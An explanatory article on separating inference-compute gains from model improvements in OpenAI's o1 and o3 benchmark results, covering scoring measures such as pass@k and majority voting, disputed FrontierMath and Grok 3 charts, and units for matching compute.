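# How much of the o1 and o3 benchmark gains came from inference compute and how much from a better model

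## Chat models, reasoning models and the ways to spend compute on an answer

o1 and o3 are large language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, previewed o3 that December and released it in April 2025. Both models scored far above GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of mid-2024, on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Both also used far more inference compute (or test-time compute), which is the computation a model spends on answering a question, as opposed to the computation that went into training it. Their higher scores could therefore come from a better model, from a bigger budget per answer, or from some mixture, and the scores alone do not reveal the proportions.

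The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for the strongest high-school students in the United States, shows the difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved about 9% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, and 13% when its most common answer in 64 attempts was counted. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts. o1's lead is therefore between 61 and 84 percentage points, depending on which scores one compares. Even in the 61-point comparison, o1 wrote very long solutions while GPT-4o wrote short ones.

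### What reasoning training changes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It generates one token at a time, and each token takes computation, so a longer output takes more. A chat model such as GPT-4o begins its reply almost at once. It may write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, but it has had no extended training in making those steps lead to a correct answer.

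A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, called the base model, and then goes through reasoning training. During this phase the model writes chains of thought for many problems, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, favours the chains that end in correct answers. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, but reported that the model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one was failing. Users do not see this text, but according to OpenAI's developer guide they pay for its tokens as output, and a model may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens for one problem.

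Reasoning training therefore makes the model better at solving problems and also makes it write much more text while solving them. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the benchmark gains, mostly because the two happen together.

### Three ways to spend more on one question

The most direct way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason longer within a single attempt. On OpenAI's later o-series models, a setting called reasoning effort (low, medium or high) controls this. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says that one long run gives the model room to explore and to fix mistakes.

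Another way to spend compute is to ask a model the same question many times and submit the most common answer. The attempts differ because language models choose their tokens partly at random. This kind of voting doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it does require answers that can be matched and counted, such as the whole numbers used in AIME. Two essays or computer programs will rarely match.

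An evaluator can also have a model make many attempts and use a scorer to choose one. The scorer may be a second model trained to judge solutions, or a mechanical test, such as running a program on sample inputs. OpenAI used both at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It trained o1 further on programming, used the resulting model to generate many candidate programs for each problem, and submitted 50 of them. The model earned 213 points when test results and a learned scorer guided the selection. The same model would have averaged 156 with random selection. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection strategy.

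Researchers often call voting and scoring parallel scaling, and call the longer reasoning a model is trained to do internal scaling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses this division and adds sequential scaling, in which a model improves its earlier answer over several rounds. o1 does some of that revision inside its chain of thought.

### Four scores from the same ten attempts

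Each way of spending compute has its own scoring measure, and the measures can give completely different results for the same set of attempts. In an invented example, a model attempts a question ten times. The correct answer is 204, and a scorer rates each attempt between 0 and 1.

| Attempt | Answer | Scorer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 204 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 96 | 0.20 |
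| 5 | 204 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 180 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 310 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 180 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 204 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.15 |

Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in a single attempt. Here three attempts in ten are correct, so the best estimate of pass@1 is 30%.

Cons@k, short for consensus, is the score when the model answers k times and only the most common answer counts. Here the wrong answer 180 has four votes and the correct answer 204 has three, so cons@10 is 0%. Voting lowers the score from a pass@1 of 30% because the model's most common answer is wrong. If no wrong answer had appeared more than twice, 204 would have won with its three votes and cons@10 would have been 100%, with pass@1 still at 30%.

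Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone could tell which. Pass@10 is 100% here. For a smaller k, one could try every possible group of k attempts and count the groups that contain a correct answer. Chen and colleagues turned this into a formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With n attempts, of which c are correct,

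pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For three attempts out of the ten above, this gives 1 − 35/120, or 71%. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.7³, gives 66%, and Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut comes out too low on average. The formula assumes independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and works best when n is large relative to k.

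Best-of-k selection measures accuracy when a scorer picks which of the k attempts to submit. Here the scorer rates attempt 5 highest, at 0.88, and that attempt is correct, so best-of-10 is 100%. A slightly worse scorer might have rated attempt 8 highest, which is wrong, and best-of-10 would have been 0%. A scorer that chose at random would be right 30% of the time, the same as pass@1. No scorer can beat pass@k, because it can only pick a correct answer if at least one attempt is correct.

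Ten attempts by one model at one question have produced scores of 30%, 0%, 100% and 100%, depending on how the attempts were scored. A benchmark score averages such results over all its questions, which reduces the differences between scoring methods but doesn't remove them. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents organise scattered information, a majority vote over three runs used three times as many tokens and added half a point to GPT-5.6 Terra's score. Using the answer key to pick the best run added 4.5 points. This kind of score, called coverage, measures what a model can occasionally produce, and a user without the answer key may never benefit from it.

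### Why scores follow the logarithm of compute

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart on which AIME accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as the model reasoned longer. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute added a roughly constant number of points. Many other models and tests show the same pattern. Ord, for example, found it for Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition questions.

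Repeated attempts can produce such a line. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, this chance is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and almost 100% after a thousand. The question goes from mostly failed to mostly solved at around 1/p attempts. Suppose a benchmark has similar numbers of questions with p near 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve most of another group, so coverage rises by a similar amount each time.

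A similar argument applies to longer reasoning, with the amount of work a question requires taking the place of 1/p. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would need. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, one-hour tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. These were software and cybersecurity tasks, so the exact relation may not hold for exam questions. But where difficulty varies this widely, each increase in the token budget lets a model solve more of the test.

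Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten, and its straight part is the middle of an S-shaped curve. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that repeated sampling, with someone checking for a correct answer, also gives a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. A rising line on such a chart is therefore weak evidence of refined reasoning. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a curve that levels off at a higher score.

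On some benchmarks, scores level off early or even fall as models use more compute. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models of 32 billion parameters on AIME problems and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model in AISI's tests stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work.

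When scores are still rising with compute, comparing them doesn't show which model is better unless the compute budgets are known. Suppose a model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A rival that scores 20 points higher with 100 times the compute has shown no advantage, since the first model would have gained 20 points from the same increase. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers a score at one fixed level of spending adequate when performance flattens early, but less useful when it keeps climbing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, go further and ask evaluators to publish the whole curve of score against compute and to compare generations of models at equal budgets.

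### The models and their dates

Several versions of o1 and o3 had similar names, and their scores are not interchangeable. The dates here come from OpenAI's announcements and from the version names in its list of model retirements, *Deprecations*.

- GPT-4o, May 2024: the chat model that serves as the usual baseline.
- o1-preview, 12 September 2024: an early version of o1, which OpenAI released on the day it published scores for both.
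- o1, December 2024: the full model, three months after its first published scores.
- o3-preview, December 2024: the version behind the 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and different from the o3 that customers later received.
- o3-mini, 31 January 2025: a smaller and cheaper reasoning model.
- o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025: the released o3, with a smaller companion.
- o3-pro, 10 June 2025: the same underlying model as o3, with more reasoning per answer.

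OpenAI has since retired the series. It removed o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 and o3 in August. It has also deprecated both in its API, the service through which developers run its models. There, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and OpenAI's current schedule ends access to o3 and o3-pro on 11 December. After that, anyone who studies these models will depend largely on results already published.

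Adjustable reasoning is now standard, so the question of how much of a score comes from the model and how much from inference compute also applies to models newer than o1 and o3. Reasoning can no longer be switched off in OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists effort levels from low to max for Claude Fable 5.2, and open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 have a similar setting. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a 2026 position paper, illustrates the ambiguity with GPT-5.5, which scored 41.4% on the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with parallel attempts and tools, scored 57.2%, and leaderboards listed both results as GPT-5.5.

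### The three parts of a gain

The gap between two models' published scores can have three parts. The first comes from more attempts, and it disappears when both models get the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them. The second comes from longer reasoning, and it disappears when both models also write the same number of tokens per attempt. The third is whatever gap remains, and only this part shows that one model does more with the same compute. A comparison that holds compute equal in this way is called compute-matched.

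The effects of the token budget and the model cannot always be fully separated. A reasoning model learns in training to make good use of 20,000 tokens, so the benefit of those tokens comes partly from the budget and partly from the model. OpenAI also tended to scale up training and inference together. In its o3 release post, OpenAI (2025) reported a tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning at inference.

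The split also depends on whether the budget or the model is changed first. Suppose an older model scores 20% on a small budget and 30% on a large one, while a newer model scores 30% and 60%. The total gain, from the older model on the small budget to the newer model on the large one, is 40 points. If the budget is raised first, compute accounts for 10 points and the model for 30. If the model is changed first, the shares are reversed. This example is realistic, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pull further ahead at large budgets. Analysts who agree on every score can therefore still divide the gain differently if they compare the models at different budgets.

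## Finding the compute budget behind an announced score

Comparing two models at equal inference compute requires knowing how much each used, which companies rarely publish. Readers usually have to work it out from captions, footnotes and remarks at launch events. The relevant details are how many attempts the model made at each question, what rule produced the final answer from them, how long it reasoned on each attempt, and which tools it had. The model version also matters, because o3-preview and the released o3 were different models.

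### OpenAI's table of September 2024

In its o1 announcement, OpenAI stated how many attempts most of its scores were based on. An appendix lists percentage scores for single attempts and for a majority vote over 64 attempts, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Test and scoring rule | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
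| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, cons@64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

A vote over 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much inference compute as one attempt. On AIME, it added 9 points to o1's score and 12 to o1-preview's. But o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt, much higher than o1-preview's 56.7% with 64. Extra attempts therefore cannot explain o1's lead over o1-preview on this exam, though longer reasoning within each attempt still might.

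On GPQA, the same 64-fold increase added only 0.7 points to o1's score. Voting lowers the score on questions where the most common answer is wrong, so o1's gains and losses must have been either both small or nearly equal. In biology, voting lowered o1's score from 69.2% to 68.4%. Voting added 5 points to o1-preview's GPQA score, so o1 led o1-preview by 4 points with one attempt each but trailed it by 0.3 points with 64.

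On AIME, o1 scored 93% with 1,000 attempts and a scoring model, 10 points higher than with a vote over 64 attempts, but it used about 16 times as many attempts. OpenAI did not publish results for a vote over 1,000 attempts or a ranking of 64, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the gain came from the extra attempts and how much from the scorer.

A pass@1 score can also involve a large compute budget. OpenAI ran o1 at what it called the maximal test-time compute setting unless it specified otherwise, so the 74.4% comes from single attempts with very long reasoning. The announcement does not give that setting in tokens, seconds or dollars.

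The announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% (1.8 of 15 problems) in the text and 9.3% (1.4 problems) in the table. Neither is the 13.4% from voting, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. The gap to o1 is 62 points using the score in the text and 65 using the one in the table. The ratio changes more, with o1 solving six times as many problems as GPT-4o by the first score and eight times as many by the second.

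### The December 2024 chart

OpenAI previewed o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Willison (2024) recorded the charts in *Live blog* as they appeared on screen. On AIME 2024, o1-preview scored 56.7%, o1 scored 83.3% and o3 scored 96.7%. On GPQA Diamond, their scores were 78.3%, 78.0% and 87.7%, respectively.

All four scores for the older models equal the cons@64 figures from September, and none equals a pass@1 figure. OpenAI evidently reused the 64-attempt votes. This also explains why o1 looks no better than o1-preview in the GPQA chart. A chart of single attempts would have shown o1 ahead, at 77.3% against 73.3%.

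It is less certain that o3-preview's 96.7% also came from a vote. It may have, since a chart would normally use the same rule for every bar, and the presenters attributed other o3 scores to heavy compute. In Coconote's transcript of the event, they said the model's rating on the programming site Codeforces came from their most aggressive compute settings. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter analysis written that day, treated this rating as coming from a vote over an undisclosed number of attempts.

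The AIME score alone doesn't show whether OpenAI took a vote across several attempts or ran the model once. The two AIME papers set each year contain 30 problems in total, so 96.7% is 29 correct answers. A vote gives one final answer per problem, so it usually produces a whole number of correct answers. A single run through both papers would too, though a vote is more likely. OpenAI never published the selection rule, the number of attempts or the amount of reasoning behind the 96.7%, so the compute budget is unknown.

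The improvement from o1 to o3-preview on AIME is 22 points measured from o1's single attempts, 13 from its 64-attempt vote, or 4 from its 1,000 ranked attempts. Four points is little more than one problem in 30. If o3-preview also voted over 64 attempts, the 13-point gap compares equal numbers of attempts, although their lengths may differ. If it made more than 64, some of the 13 points came from the additional attempts. If it made only one, the 22-point gap is the fair comparison, and OpenAI's chart understated the progress.

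Results from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 are not evidence of how o3-preview reached its score, for which no budget was stated. OpenAI reported that the released model, with Python, solved 98.4% of the AIME 2025 problems at pass@1 and 100% with a vote over eight attempts. It could therefore score above 96% without a vote, but these problems were from a different year, and Python lets a model check its arithmetic or search through many cases. OpenAI itself warned against comparing these results with those of models that had no tools.

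### FrontierMath: 25% in December, 10% in April

The largest disagreement over an o3 score concerned FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, introduced the test in November 2024. At that time, about a quarter of the problems were at the level of undergraduate competitions, half were at graduate level and a quarter resembled research problems. No model had solved more than 2% of them.

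In the December livestream, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time settings". The bar for o3 on the accompanying chart had a dark lower part and a light upper part. *o3*, a forum post about the announcement, estimated that the dark part ended at about 7% and noted that OpenAI had not said what the light part meant. *o3 - wow*, a video commentary, took the dark part to be the score from single attempts and the light part to be the score from voting, but acknowledged that the announcement had not said so. This was a reasonable guess, because OpenAI had used solid and shaded bars that way in September.

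*o3, Oh My*, by thezvi, quotes Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu describing the result as 25.2% at pass@1. This may still be compatible with a vote, because some people use pass@1 to mean that a system submits one final answer, however many attempts it made privately before choosing. A vote over 1,000 attempts would count as pass@1 in that sense. Besiroglu's description does rule out coverage. The forum poster had first guessed that o3 took a vote over something like 128 attempts, and later added that the score was not coverage.

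Besiroglu put o1-preview at about 2% with one attempt, and about 6% when a correct answer in any of eight attempts counted. If the dark part of o3's bar used conditions similar to those behind the 2%, the new model gained about 5 points under ordinary conditions and another 18 when OpenAI switched to the aggressive settings. Most of the jump from 2% to 25% would then depend on the larger budget. But we can't attribute those 18 points to compute alone, because OpenAI published no score for o1 under the same aggressive settings, and an older model might have gained much less from them.

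Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the released model solved about 10% of the problems. It came third, behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini.

The drop from 25% to 10% is too large to be explained by chance. The standard error (the typical size of random variation) is about 3 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and about 2 points for a score of 10% on 290 problems, so the difference is around four times the combined error. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute or a stronger scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools and manages its attempts. It also pointed out that the problem set had changed, from 180 problems in the November 2024 version to 290 in the February 2025 version. Others pointed to a difference between the two models.

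The change of problems can explain only part of the drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set kept all the original problems, o3 would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 16%, even if it had failed all 110 new ones, which is unlikely. To score 10%, it must also have failed many problems it had solved before.

There is good evidence that the released o3 differs from o3-preview, the version the ARC Prize Foundation had tested on its own puzzles. According to Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25 o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025), the foundation said that OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and that it had smaller compute tiers. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the released model was optimised for real-world use and speed, which could produce differences on benchmarks. Both statements describe changes to the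 model and its compute budget together, so neither shows which mattered more.

Epoch AI observed that OpenAI's December results included a lower score, shown in the lower part of the bar, that was consistent with Epoch AI's own 10%. That lower score, 7% on 180 problems, is uncertain by about 2 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 10% on 290 problems. So o3-preview scored about as well under its more modest settings as the released o3 did in Epoch AI's test. The aggressive settings, with more compute, a stronger scaffold, or both, are therefore the most likely source of most of the gap. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI did not say what the modest settings were.

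o3-mini also scored lower in Epoch AI's evaluation than in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI (2025) reported in January that the model, at high effort and prompted to use Python, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. OpenAI called the number provisional, and the chart beside it showed results without tools. In Epoch AI's April ranking, o3-mini placed below o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%. Python alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Epoch AI's published procedure also lets models run Python.

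After the December announcement, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see their solutions except for a planned holdout set of 50. OpenAI's Nat McAleese had described the test as held out, meaning that the model had not trained on it. If training on the solutions had raised o3-preview's score, it should also have raised the score in the dark part of the bar, which was low. Access to the solutions therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the settings, though it is a good reason to want tests that no developer can see.

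None of these percentages can be compared with current FrontierMath scores, because a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrected set has 338 problems, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first when the set was released, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched a reasoning model called Grok 3 and tested it on that year's AIME, which was only a week old. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% at the highest level of test-time compute, cons@64, which takes a majority vote over 64 answers. OpenAI staff publicly objected to xAI's chart comparing Grok 3 with rival models. According to Inside Telecom's *xAI's Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*, the chart left out the cons@64 score of o3-mini at high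 effort.

The omission reversed the ranking. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists single-attempt scores of 77.3% for Grok 3, 82% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, and 86.6% for o3-mini at high effort. Grok 3 trailed o3-mini by 9 points when each model had one attempt, but taking a vote over 64 attempts raised Grok 3's score by 16 points, which put it 7 points ahead of o3-mini's single-attempt score.

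Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was only following OpenAI's practice. He had a point, since OpenAI's December chart showed voted scores for o1-preview and o1 without the pass@1 scores it had published in September. But that chart compared only OpenAI's models, and at least o1-preview and o1 had the same number of attempts. xAI's chart compared its own model's voted score with a competitor's unvoted score.

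Even the single-attempt ranking is uncertain. The 86.6% came from MathArena, an outside evaluator, while xAI measured Grok 3 itself. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so o3-mini's lead is about three problems. Adding the missing cons@64 score would have equalised the number of attempts, but the models may still have generated very different amounts of text in each attempt. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* made this objection at the time, arguing that readers could not work out the inference cost of any model shown without knowing what the shaded regions on the charts stood for.

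### A checklist for reading a score

These questions apply to any announced result. If an answer is missing, recording it as unpublished is better than assuming that the conditions matched another model's.

- Which version of the model took the test, and when? OpenAI gave o1 a Codeforces rating of 1,673 in September 2024 and 1,891 in December, under the same name. A date or a full version name is safer than a product name.

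- How many attempts did the model make at each question? The answer is often in the caption, or in the meaning of a bar's shading. A label may also cover only one of several numbers. xAI marked Grok 3's 93.3% as cons@64, but in the same paragraph it gave Grok 3 mini 95.8% on AIME 2024 without saying how many attempts that took.

- What rule produced the final answer? It could be a vote, a scoring model, a mechanical test, or an answer key that counts any correct attempt. "First attempt" and "pass@1" need particular care, because they may describe the number of answers submitted instead of the number generated.

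- How long did the model reason? A named effort level is useful but incomplete. On AIME, o3-mini roughly matched o1-mini at low effort and o1 at medium effort, and beat both at high effort, so the setting alone moved it past two other models. Nor does "high" have to mean the same number of tokens for two different models. The highest setting may not even yield a usable score: in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, the released o3 failed to respond or timed out so often at high effort that the foundation reported results only for low and medium.

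- Was there a limit on tokens, and what happened when the model reached it? Epoch AI's current FrontierMath procedure is a good example of full disclosure. A model may use at most 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. At 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. If it passes the hard limit without submitting, it scores zero. Such a limit gives the most that a model could have spent, though not what it actually spent.

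- Which tools and scaffold did the model have? On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, OpenAI reported 39% for o3-mini with a public scaffold and 61% with an internal one designed to get the most out of the model. Those 22 points separate two scores of the same model, both at high effort.

- Which questions were in the test? Companies sometimes run a subset. OpenAI's SWE-bench results for o3-mini and o3 used 477 tasks that worked on its own systems, and it said that it had excluded 23 others. Changes like this are harmless if every model in a comparison answers the same questions, but they can spoil a comparison between announcements.

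- Where did the older model's score come from? A company may rerun the older model, copy a published figure, or use a later version. GPT-4o scores 50.6% on GPQA in OpenAI's September table and 53.6% in xAI's. Three points matter little next to the 27-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, but they are nearly as large as the 4-point gap between o1-preview and o1.

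## Choosing the unit in which compute is matched

Even when the budget behind a score is known, an evaluator can match it in attempts, tokens, arithmetic operations, dollars or minutes, and the choice can change which method looks better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested an open 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using either one long chain of thought or a vote over many chains. To reach about 83%, the single chain needed roughly a ninth as many tokens as the vote, but the vote finished 1.6 times faster.

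### Attempts and tokens

The number of attempts is the easiest quantity to match, and companies often publish it. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) argues that counting attempts is equivalent to counting computation when one model works on one task and its outputs have similar lengths. A comparison of GPT-4o with o1 doesn't meet these conditions, because a single attempt by o1 can be many times as long as one by GPT-4o.

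Attempts can also differ in length within one model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two results for o3-preview on 400 public puzzles, one with 6 attempts per puzzle and one with 1,024. The second run made 171 times as many attempts but used only 86 times as many tokens, so its attempts were about half as long on average, unless one of the token counts is wrong. This difference affects cost estimates. ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the larger run. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* estimated it at $1.15 million by multiplying the smaller run's $6,677 by 172, ARC Prize's rough figure for the extra compute. Using the published token count instead, at the same price per token, gives $570,000.

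*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced budget-aware evaluation, which compares elaborate prompting methods with a simple majority vote on the same budget, counted in queries, tokens or money. In one such method, a debate, six copies of GPT-3.5 answered a question and then revised their answers over further rounds, using 18 queries in total. A vote over independent answers did at least as well with a similar number of queries. The vote's advantage was larger when the budget was counted in tokens, because each debater had to read the earlier rounds before replying. Much of the published benefit of the elaborate methods had come from their larger budgets.

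Wang and colleagues preferred tokens to the other two units, partly because tokens reflect both waiting time and cost. But a token count doesn't account for model size. A large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one, so two models with the same token budget can use very different amounts of compute.

### Operations per token

Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the individual additions and multiplications a model performs. Each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOPs for each token it generates. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this approximation. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N counts only these active parameters.

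For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to generate 10,000 tokens. A model with 10 billion could generate 100,000 tokens with the same number of operations. If both models generated the same number of tokens, the smaller one would use only a tenth of the larger one's compute.

The 2N rule is too low for long chains of thought. Before writing each token, a model also compares it with the earlier tokens in its context, a step called attention, and this work grows with the length of the context. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) puts the operations for one token at

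2N + 4 × layers × heads × head size × L,

where L is the number of tokens in the context. The layers, heads and head size describe the model's internal structure and do not change as it writes.

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) gives figures for a model of roughly 7 billion parameters. Its weights take about 14 billion operations per token, choosing the next token from the vocabulary takes another 1 billion, and attention takes 524,288 for each token in the context. At a context of about 26,600 tokens, attention takes as many operations as the weights. Attention would add less than 2% to the total if this model wrote 50 solutions of 1,000 tokens each, but 87% if it wrote one solution of 50,000 tokens. The long solution would therefore take 1.8 times as many operations as the 50 short ones for the same number of tokens.

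A count of operations leaves out the time it takes to move data. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context and reads them back from memory as it generates new tokens. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) converted this memory traffic into an equivalent number of operations and added it to the arithmetic. The change affected small models most, because their stored context is large relative to their size. The smallest model tested occupied 1.2 gigabytes but needed 3.5 gigabytes to store a context of 32,000 tokens.

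Counting memory traffic as well as arithmetic changed which model was the best choice on AIME 2024. With arithmetic alone, models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters were the best choice over some meaningful range of budgets. With memory traffic included, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at low accuracy, and the smallest model was the best choice only where it solved almost no problems.

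Outsiders cannot do these calculations for o1 or o3 because OpenAI has not published the number of active parameters, the number of layers or the attention design of either model, or of GPT-4o. It also doesn't disclose how many requests it processes together, which affects the cost of each token. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) describes the same limit for any model used through a company's API, where researchers can count tokens exactly but cannot observe operations. Any comparison of GPT-4o and o1 by tokens therefore depends on the assumption that they do similar amounts of work per token. If they do, equal token budgets are nearly equal compute budgets, apart from attention.

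### The cost of choosing an answer

Best-of-k selection also uses compute to score the attempts, whereas a majority vote uses almost none beyond the attempts. The scorer may process each solution once and output a number, or it may generate its own chain of thought about whether the solution is correct.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied scorers that write out their reasoning. If a model produces S solutions, checks each one V times, and writes λ times as many tokens in a check as in a solution, the total cost is

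S × (1 + λV),

measured in units of one solution. In their main experiment a check could be twice as long as a solution, so a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any. With the number of solutions as the budget, the scorer looked four times as efficient as voting, since it reached the same accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. With the checks included, it needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. It did eventually score 3.8% higher than the best vote, but with 128 times the compute.

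A small scorer that reads each solution once takes much less compute than one that reasons about each solution. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of comparison to reasoning models and measures both operations and time. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem with a 32-billion-parameter model took 2 × 10¹⁶ operations on average. A 1.5-billion-parameter scorer that read each solution once added 2% to this, while a scorer that reasoned about each solution added more than 150%.

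Used alone, the small scorer chose a correct answer on 60.8% of the problems, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Combining its ratings with the votes raised accuracy to 69.1% and took almost no extra compute. The reasoning scorer used more than half of the total compute, which left less for generating solutions when the budget was limited.

OpenAI did not give the size of the scoring model behind o1's 93% on AIME. If the model was small and read each attempt once, the 1,000 attempts account for nearly all the compute. If it reasoned at length about each attempt, the total could have been more than twice the compute used for the attempts alone.

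### Elapsed time

A model has to write a chain of thought one token at a time, but it can work on several attempts at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes total work from depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A hundred parallel attempts of equal length take a hundred times as much work as one of them, but have the same depth.

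On a single Nvidia H100 chip, Montgomery and colleagues measured 273 seconds for one attempt at an AIME problem and 288 seconds for four. The three extra attempts added only 15 seconds because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory at every step, and one reading can serve several attempts. This advantage shrinks as the chip nears its capacity, and 128 attempts took 5,514 seconds, about 20 times as long as one.

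A company with many chips can run more attempts at once, so matching runs by elapsed time can hide most of a difference in compute. When ARC Prize tested o3-preview on 100 semi-private puzzles, the larger run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long per puzzle (13.8 minutes against 1.3).

Speed also depends on how a provider runs the model. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the trade-off between speed and cost on ordinary data-centre chips. In a simplified version of the calculation, generating tokens at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest option. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of computation unless the hardware and load are known.

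### Price and the repricing of o3-preview

Price is a practical unit because it combines models of different sizes, input and output tokens, and the cost of a scorer in one number, and because it is what a customer pays. But it includes the provider's profit margin. Erdil estimated that the companies serving two open Llama models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Any company can offer those models, which limits the markup, but OpenAI was the only source of o1 and doesn't publish its margin.

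Prices can also change while the model stays the same. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3's output from $40 to $8 per million tokens. OpenAI's announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), attributed the cut to more efficient serving of the "same exact model". GPT-4o's output cost $10 per million tokens at the time (Willison, 2025). If a comparison gave both models the same budget for output tokens, GPT-4o would have had four tokens for every o3 token before the cut and 0.8 afterwards, which could have changed which model the evaluation favoured.

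The effect was even larger for o3-preview, which never had a price of its own. Its high-compute run on the semi-private puzzles used 5.7 billion tokens for 100 tasks, or 57 million per task. ARC Prize estimated the cost using the prices of three other OpenAI models at different dates, including o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more compute per answer.

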